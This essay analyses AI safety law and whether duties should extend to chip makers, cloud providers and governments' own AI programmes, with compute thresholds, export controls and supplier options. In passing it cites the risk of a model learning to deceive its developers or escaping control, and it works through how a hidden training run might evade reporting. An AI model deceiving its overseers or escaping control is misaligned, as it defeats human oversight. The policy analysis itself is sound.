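# Regulating AI Chip Makers and Governments' Own AI Programmes Alongside AI Developers

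## Whom AI safety rules cover and whom they leave out

Governments use AI safety regulation to try to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, such as help with building a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system that escapes its operator's control. Most of these laws apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The firms that make AI chips and rent out computing power have few safety duties, although no developer could train a model without them. Governments' own military, intelligence and research programmes mostly fall outside these laws, sometimes because of an express exemption and sometimes because the legal definitions do not fit public bodies well.

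Many of the rules depend on *compute*, the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. The usual unit for a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a single chip would need about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in most American legislation, and a cluster of 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

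### From chip-making machine to user

The supply chain starts with the machines that make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns, and firms such as Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan build equipment that deposits and etches each layer. Fabrication plants, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, use these machines to turn silicon wafers into processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough for it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

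Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no fabrication plant and pays TSMC to make the processors it sells. Data centre operators connect thousands of these chips, and cloud providers rent out the computing power. Developers train their models on hardware they own or rent. The users at the end of the chain may be banks, armies or individuals using a chatbot. One company can do several of these jobs. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, but the frontier safety laws impose duties on it only because it trains models.

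Suppliers, the firms upstream of the developer, do face *export control*, which requires them to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the American system. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps a control list of more than 3,000 items, including advanced chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. It also keeps an Entity List of companies and individuals to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. Some clauses depend on how an item will be used. For example, an exporter who suspects that a buyer will use an item to make chemical weapons needs a licence even if the item would not otherwise require one. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United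 States can also count as an export.

These export rules depend on the destination, the buyer and a short list of forbidden uses. An American chip maker that sells to an American data centre needs no export licence and has no general duty to find out what the customer will train. The United States briefly had a somewhat broader rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make companies report on the training, security and testing of their largest models. It also made them report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

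### What developers must do

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 created the legal category of "general-purpose AI model", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Companies that put such models on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not belong in the class. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model, mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model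 against theft.

American states chose a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on it, and requires frontier developers to notify the state's emergency office of critical safety incidents. Only *large* frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has taken much the same approach since it was amended in 2026, and Illinois passed a third measure, SB 315, that year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. One of the failed bills, California's SB 1047, would have regulated suppliers by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train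 a frontier model. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would place its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

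The bill places more duties on larger developers. Any frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year and submit regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. Commerce officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

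| Law or bill | Training compute | Money test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | None |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 36 months: above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending (large); above $5 billion and at least $10 billion (very large) |

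The FRONTIER Act barely covers suppliers. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary may suspend its development or use. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knowingly acts in concert with them. A cloud provider that kept renting out chips for a suspended training run could plausibly fall under that clause and face penalties of up to $10 million a day, but it would have no duties under the bill before the order. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois measures as its targets. A company that only makes or rents out chips is not an AI developer under the bill's definition, so states could apparently still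 regulate it.

The bill's prospects are unclear. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the end of that month, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not introduce a bill of their own before the November election. Rival plans from OpenAI and Anthropic both call for testing developers' models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, under which a government centre would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

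Elsewhere, even developers have few binding duties. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Of these jurisdictions, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. China does host frontier developers, but its 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

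### Whether a government body can be a developer

The EU Act's duties for AI models apply to "providers", which it defines to include public authorities and agencies as well as companies. A ministry that trained a general-purpose model and offered it on the European market would have to produce the same documentation as OpenAI. If it kept the model for its own staff, it would probably have to produce much less, because the duties depend on the model being placed on the market.

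SB 53 applies to a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The courts would have to decide whether a California state agency counts as a "person". The law does not reach federal agencies, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations without the consent of Congress.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act covers an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce". It doesn't define "entity", and it neither lists nor exempts federal agencies. The word may matter because in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) the Supreme Court applied a presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, and a lawyer could argue that "entity" is broader. But the rest of the bill fits agencies poorly. It covers only models that someone makes available or uses in commerce, which hardly describes a model inside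 a classified facility. Its upper tiers depend on gross revenue, whereas agencies are funded mainly by appropriations. To collect a penalty, the Attorney General might have to sue another federal department. As drafted, the bill probably does not cover an agency's own model, though its sponsors could clarify this by adding one sentence.

### What the exemptions remove

Some AI rules expressly exclude state activity. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity does so. The exemption therefore depends on purpose, and it can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

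Whether the Act covers a dual-use system depends on the word "exclusively". Suppose a company writes software that finds people and vehicles in drone footage. If it sells the software only to armies for military work, the Act does not apply. If it also offers the software to coastguards searching for shipwreck survivors, the product comes under the Act and the company must comply with whatever duties apply to it. Under recital 24, the armies' military use remains exempt. The same recital brings a purely military system under the Act when it is used for civilian work, even temporarily. If an army lent its software to the police to watch a demonstration, the police would have to make sure that this use complied with the Act.

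The military exemption in Article 2(3) does not fit general-purpose models well, because it refers only to AI systems, while the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both systems and models. A frontier model on open sale has civilian customers, so its developer must still meet the duties for general-purpose models even if it also has military contracts. It is less clear whether those duties would apply to a model that a company trained for one defence ministry and offered to nobody else.

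Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's protein model would qualify if only its own biologists used it in their experiments, but not if the university sold it to hospitals as a diagnostic tool. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

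The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024 that focuses mainly on governments. Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, and gives parties more latitude over other private companies. But the same article exempts much of the state's most dangerous work, including all national defence. A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption rests on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The article also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

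The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both define "catastrophic risk" to cover certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but both exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion has part of the effect of Europe's military exemption, which American frontier law lacks. For example, a developer that sold a model for use in air strikes would not have to count deaths from a lawful strike among the risks it manages.

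### In-house, funded and bought programmes

State AI programmes come in three kinds, and the laws treat them differently. In the first, an agency builds a model in-house. An intelligence service that trains a model on intercepted messages, for example, falls outside nearly all the rules described above, because the EU Act excludes national security purposes and the American definitions are written for developers that do business and earn revenue.

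A government can also fund the work in public laboratories, where the legal position depends on who runs the laboratory. The US Department of Energy owns its national laboratories, but contractors operate most of them, and these private bodies could count as a "person" or an "entity". In Europe, the exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act covers a laboratory's model built purely for science, but would not cover a general-purpose model that officials also use for administration. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research.

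The most familiar government models are those bought from developers. The developer keeps its ordinary duties for the model, but the agency's use of it may be exempt. Under the FRONTIER Act, where national security requires confidentiality, the developer may delay publishing its report on the model until it deploys the model elsewhere, provided that it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the confidential deployment. If only the military ever used a version, the public might never see the report on it. The categories can also overlap, since an agency may buy a model and then retrain it on secret data. The bill counts later training towards the compute threshold, but it does not settle whether retraining a model would make the agency a developer.

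### The two proposed extensions

One proposal would extend safety duties to the chip makers and cloud providers that supply AI developers. They might have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones (a *know-your-customer duty*), track where chips go, or build features into the hardware that report on or limit its use. The other proposal would apply safety rules to governments' own AI programmes by narrowing the exemptions, giving an independent body authority over military and research AI, or having states agree to inspect one another.

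A government can regulate AI chip makers without regulating its own AI programmes, or the reverse. It could track every advanced chip in the world and leave its army's models unregulated. A state that wants chip controls to keep a military lead has reason to do this. A legislature could also require its defence ministry to test models as private developers must, without placing any new duty on chip sellers.

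## The case for regulating developers only

People who would leave chip makers, governments or both outside AI safety rules give different reasons, so an objection to one argument may not answer the others. Two American policy scholars think the risk comes from how large developers behave. The head of Nvidia wants lawmakers to regulate finished products. A group of governance researchers thinks military AI needs rules too, but expects them to take much longer than civilian ones. The Pentagon's AI chief objects to slowing down when rivals are not.

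### The developer's conduct as the source of risk

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for *entity-based regulation*, in which a frontier AI law applies to large developers as organisations. Most current laws instead apply to a model once its training compute passes a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this trigger is already out of date. OpenAI trained its o1 model, released in 2024, to reason before answering, and the model performs better with more computing power per answer. A training threshold doesn't count the computing power used to answer. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training, for example whether to include failed runs.

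Their other main premise is that much of the risk lies outside any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage internal safety systems. Or a company might own a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, along with a weaker model that does. Testing each model separately might not reveal the danger the two could pose together.

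Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make it riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The sample law in their paper covers any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The duties could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

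The paper addresses rules on models and uses, but its reasoning also gives a case for leaving chip makers out of regulation. Developers, not chip makers, decide how to test models, whom to hire and when to deploy, so a duty on developers falls on those who can carry it out.

The same reasoning would apply to a state laboratory. Spies can steal an algorithm from a defence ministry as well as from a company, and an insider can sabotage either. The spending trigger would suit a public body better than the FRONTIER Act's revenue tests do, though an agency that only bought finished models would not meet the trigger, however much it paid. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about companies throughout, and some of their safeguards against evasion, such as looking behind a shell company to its owner, come from company law. But I see nothing in their premises that separates a public laboratory from a private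 one. Anyone who uses their argument to exempt the state needs a further reason, such as secrecy or military necessity.

The most worrying objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that dangerous capabilities may spread until models well behind the frontier can help someone build a biological weapon. The developers of those models may spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit that they have no very good answer for other developers, beyond investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure. A supporter of supplier duties would respond that a cloud provider can see customers who are too small for the spending trigger. But the supplier will find a dangerous model harder to notice if it needs less computing power.

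### What company leaders proposed in September 2026

The heads of the largest developers have also focused on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. The plans relied on the companies cooperating and, to an extent, on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

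In November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these headings mentions chip makers or a government's own programmes. Much like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Amodei says that whether someone can misuse a model, or its developer loses control of it, depends heavily on how the developer trains, tests and safeguards it.

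In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown could help it keep that lead. Amodei's call for legislation and outside evaluators partly answers this objection. It does less to address the separate worry that a law slowing only companies would let a defence ministry with its own chips continue at full speed.

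### Regulating products

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September 2026 that lawmakers should regulate the products people build with AI. Speaking at an AI meeting that King Charles held in Scotland, he said that social media is a product but AI is a technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). He noted that healthcare and transport already have their own rules, and said that legislators should add to existing law when an AI deployment goes wrong and new law is needed. He also said that companies should first test their products in sealed laboratories, as they would a car or an aircraft engine.

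The argument is stronger for chips than for models. A hospital can use an AI chip to read scans, a weather service to forecast storms, and a criminal to find flaws in a bank's software. The chip maker usually can't tell these buyers apart by looking at the order. A rule on every chip would therefore burden many harmless users to reach a few dangerous ones. The company that makes the finished product knows what it is for and can test it for that purpose. A hospital regulator also knows more about scans than a chip regulator would.

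Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion because product rules put most of the cost on its customers, and a slower race would probably mean fewer chip sales. According to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, Huang has suggested that the other side's alarm over AI-driven cyber risk doubles as a sales pitch. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are little help in deciding which is right.

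The best objection is that supplier rules need not apply to every chip. A gamer buys one processor and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands, so a know-your-customer duty could start at a few thousand chips and exempt nearly all harmless buyers. Huang's defenders could reply that large clusters also have mostly ordinary uses, such as answering chatbot queries, and that a cloud provider sees the contract and the electricity bill but not the computation. The strength of this reply depends on whether suppliers can check what their chips are doing, and engineers disagree about that.

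Product rules also apply too late to prevent some of the harms frontier laws are meant to address. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may learn to deceive its developers during training, and that its eventual users could do little to detect this. Huang's sealed laboratory would help if the developer ran the right tests before using the model itself. But a developer could use a model internally for months, or have it stolen, without ever releasing a product.

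Rules on uses are not always lighter, either. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Huang's approach could replace a few duties on very large firms with many duties on small ones.

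### Certifying countries for civilian AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, leave out military AI on purpose. They define civilian AI as everything except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They do not leave out suppliers. Their plan works as follows:

1. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) writes minimum safety standards with national regulators.
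2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In the version that the researchers sketch, a developer needs a licence for a large model, perhaps above 10²⁴ FLOP, and AI firms and large data centres need licences too. A data centre with more than about 1,000 chips could not rent computing power to an unlicensed AI firm, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.
3. The IAIO audits the country rather than its companies. It checks that the laws meet the standard and that the regulator can enforce them. A country without the staff to inspect its own companies could ask the IAIO to do it.
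4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They may also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

Suppose a company in an uncertified country trains a model, and a firm elsewhere builds it into software for reading X-rays. Hospitals in certified countries could not import the software, which would give the firm a reason to choose another model and the uncertified country a reason to improve its laws. The IAIO could go further and make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that declined to impose them would then risk losing its own certification. The researchers accept that this stronger version could collapse if a major market left, and that software is harder to control at a border than goods are.

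They borrow the design from aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that such pressure can change a country's laws, although the researchers note that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

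Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies were building most of the leading models. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. Second, civilian rules looked feasible because governments were already discussing them. Third, arms control tends to be slow and often fails, so tying civilian rules to it could delay both. They also consider military AI urgent and want governments to work on it in parallel. They expect civilian rules to help, because armed forces use civilian technology and could later adopt inspection methods that regulators had tried on companies.

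Regulating only developers leaves out governments, which have some of the strongest reasons to take risks. Trager and colleagues themselves write that military competition can be much more severe than competition between firms, and that countries behind in the race may be the most tempted to cut corners. A government could also remove a commercial project from certification by taking direct control of it.

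Supporters of regulating only developers reply that civilian rules reach the military indirectly. That argument looks stronger now than it did in 2023. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI, on in-house models built by military laboratories and others. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). A rule that made Google test Gemini would affect what these people use. But officials also plan to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks, and a civilian regulator would have no say over how the military adapted or used them there.

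### Slowing down as "unilateral disarmament"

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, opposes any slowdown that rivals do not match. He responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon took a similar view under President Biden. In May 2023, its chief information officer, John Sherman, rejected a proposed six-month pause (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

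The phrase is based on the idea of a *security dilemma*, in which one state builds weapons to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and builds more, and both may end up worse off than if neither had started. The table shows one version for AI. Each cell gives both sides' rankings of the outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American ranking first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
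| United States slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. With these rankings, neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down unless it can catch the other cheating and respond. But if both governments fear an AI accident more than they value a lead, slowing together would be the best outcome for each, and they would mainly need assurance that the other had really slowed.

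I think the best objection comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. One way to learn from a model is *distillation*, or training a new model on a stronger one's outputs. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that rivals can do this with the public models that underpin the Pentagon's systems, without breaking into the systems themselves.

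Suppose, for illustration, that American AI improves by 10 points a year, while China manages 6 on its own and also closes half of the remaining gap each year by copying. The gap settles at 8 points, since copying then adds the missing 4. If the United States slows to 8 points a year, China eventually slows to 8 as well, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but the American lead halves to 4 points. If the United States slowed below 6, China would overtake it. The objection therefore weakens the Pentagon's argument without defeating it, and its strength depends largely on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

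Outsiders have little way to find out who is ahead in AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 refers to "the AI arms race" as a settled fact. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that nobody outside the AI labs can measure this, and that the figures come from companies that profit from them. A government that overestimated its rival might refuse a joint slowdown that would have suited both.

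The argument is also weaker against rules that cause little delay. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Hiring the other seven people would not slow a training run. Requiring a model to pass its tests before use would cause more delay, and a commander might reasonably resist that during a war.

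The "unilateral disarmament" argument is also hard to use as a case for regulating developers only. The Pentagon now relies heavily on commercial models, so a law that slowed developers would slow the military too. The argument is consistent with a developers-only law if the duties are light or mainly stop other people from misusing the models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, seems to want duties that prevent misuse. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported his view that the companies are responsible for this.

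### What all four arguments assume

None of the four arguments supports regulating developers alone unless companies remain the main builders of dangerous AI. This seems broadly true of the United States today, where even the military has turned to commercial models. But suppose a government took over a leading developer's newest project and finished it in a classified facility. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning would then support regulating the facility, although they designed their proposal for firms. Huang's rules for products might never apply, because nobody would put the system on the market. Trager and colleagues' certification would no longer cover the project. The Pentagon's reasoning would excuse the project, and a Chinese one on the same grounds.

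The arguments also depend on the government enforcing the rules against companies whose products it wants. An official may have to hold back a model that failed a safety test even though the army has already ordered it.

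## The case for regulating chip makers and computing suppliers

Rules for developers work only if the regulator knows who is training a frontier model. A company that ignored SB 53 and published nothing could escape notice until its model did harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out what has become the standard argument for regulating suppliers as well. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and because chips are physical objects, suppliers can count them and withhold them. Few firms make these chips or own them in large numbers. A government could therefore ask a handful of suppliers about a project its developer had not disclosed, and could stop it by having them cut off its chips.

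The paper had nineteen authors, five of them then at OpenAI, who disagreed about which controls, if any, would be wise. They described a range of options and called some of them highly speculative.

### Why chips are easier to govern than models

Developers have made their models more capable largely by using more computing power. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chip performance per dollar doubles only roughly every two and a half years, so most of the growth has come from using more chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, based on each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

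Training is also the stage when hardware gives a regulator the most control. Until training is well advanced, the developer needs a large cluster of chips and a thief would find little worth stealing. Once the model is finished, one copy may run on a few dozen chips, and a thief can move its files to another country in an afternoon.

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because anyone who has read an algorithm can pass it on. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Chip makers publish how fast their chips are, so a regulator who knows how many chips a company has can estimate the largest model the company could train. Big clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Sastry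 and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Still, an operator might put a data centre underground or inside a factory, and a satellite photograph of the building wouldn't show what its chips were computing.

Chip production is very concentrated. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

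Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90%. On a broader measure that includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Nvidia's share of AI computing capacity at a little over 66% in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) predicts that Nvidia will lose market share as its biggest customers design their own chips. A regulator that relied only on Nvidia's sales records would miss a growing share of AI chips, but it could still count them at the factory, because TSMC makes nearly all of the customers' chips too.

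The best place to count AI chips may be later in production, after the processors are made. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced processor output in 2025, since TSMC's best production lines also serve phone makers and others. But the same four used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, so an inspector at a packaging plant would see mostly AI chips.

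By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all their computing power from cloud providers, which would be well placed to notice a large training run. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. For Google, a duty on cloud providers would mean reporting on itself, so it would add little to a duty on developers.

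Frontier developers use less than half of all AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five leading developers together used about 6 million. Rules for suppliers would therefore have to single out a minority of customers in a large and fast-growing market.

### What suppliers could have to do

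The table lists six possible duties, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | Who would comply | What the regulator would learn | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales registry | Chip makers, sellers and resellers | Who holds how many chips | Only in part, through export licensing |
| Know-your-customer checks | Cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power, and why | US rule for foreign customers proposed in 2024 |
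| Reports on large clusters | Data centre owners and cloud providers | Where the biggest clusters are and how powerful they are | US order, 2023 to January 2025 |
| Security features | Chip designers | Where chips are or how their owners use them | The more ambitious features still need research |
| Licence conditions | Chip sellers and buyers | The buyer's identity, location and plans | For exports |
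| Refusal to serve unlicensed developers | Cloud providers and chip sellers | Who sought computing power without a licence | For exports to listed buyers, but not for AI safety |

A registry would give each chip a unique identifier and record every sale or resale in a ledger that officials could audit. If 5,000 chips were missing from the data centre that had bought them, the ledger would show who last had them. Unregistered chips are unlikely to come from a rogue factory, because a factory that can make advanced processors is so difficult to build. An existing factory might under-report its output, but officials could check the number of chips it declared against the materials it bought.

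With know-your-customer checks, which come from banking, a cloud provider would find out who ultimately owns a business and what it wants the chips for. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require such checks for foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The proposal had a large gap, because an American company could have rented the same chips without any check. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well.

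*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the order's reporting rule for large clusters was practical to administer. But companies supplied the figures, and the government had no independent technical means of checking them. The order is therefore weak evidence of how a supplier would behave if it wanted to help a customer avoid detection.

Some advocates want chips that can report on their own use. Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) asked Congress to require secure hardware in chips that train advanced systems, and to make it a condition of some export licences. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, the requirement might have little effect before 2032.

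Governments already attach conditions to chip exports. A US rule of January 2026 allows officials to approve sales to China case by case for chips that perform no better than Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Belfield would apply a similar idea at home, allowing only developers who accept oversight to accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

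The most forceful duty is to refuse service. For example, a cloud provider might have to see a model's audit results before renting out the chips for a large deployment. Sastry and colleagues would have regulators set the conditions and cloud providers carry them out, since a provider earns more by approving customers. This would give the government considerable power over private companies, which an official could misuse against a critic or a rival of a favoured firm. The lighter duties carry risks too, since a regulator's file on every large training run would be an obvious target for spies.

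### Tracing a hidden training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and tells nobody. It wants to finish in 100 days, and its H100s run at 40% of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second.

- Work done by one chip: 990 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP
- Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

The cluster would make up about 0.15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Including its share of the server's electricity use, each H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so the cluster would need about 37 megawatts, not counting cooling. Which supplier would notice depends on how the developer gets the chips.

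If the developer used one cloud provider, the provider would bill it for about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $390 million at the 2023 price that Sastry and colleagues use, and could hardly overlook such a customer. The provider's records of power use and network traffic might also suggest that the chips were training a model. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

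The 2023 order might not have revealed this run. It covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, and 29,000 H100s reach less than a third of that. A cluster at the threshold would finish the run in about 29 days, so a developer willing to take longer could use a smaller one. If the chips had been part of a larger cluster that the provider did report, officials would have learned the cluster's location and total computing power, but not what this customer was doing. The order also required developers to report runs of this size, but this developer is hiding the run. A rule based on chip-hours would work better. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning as the total nears the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code.

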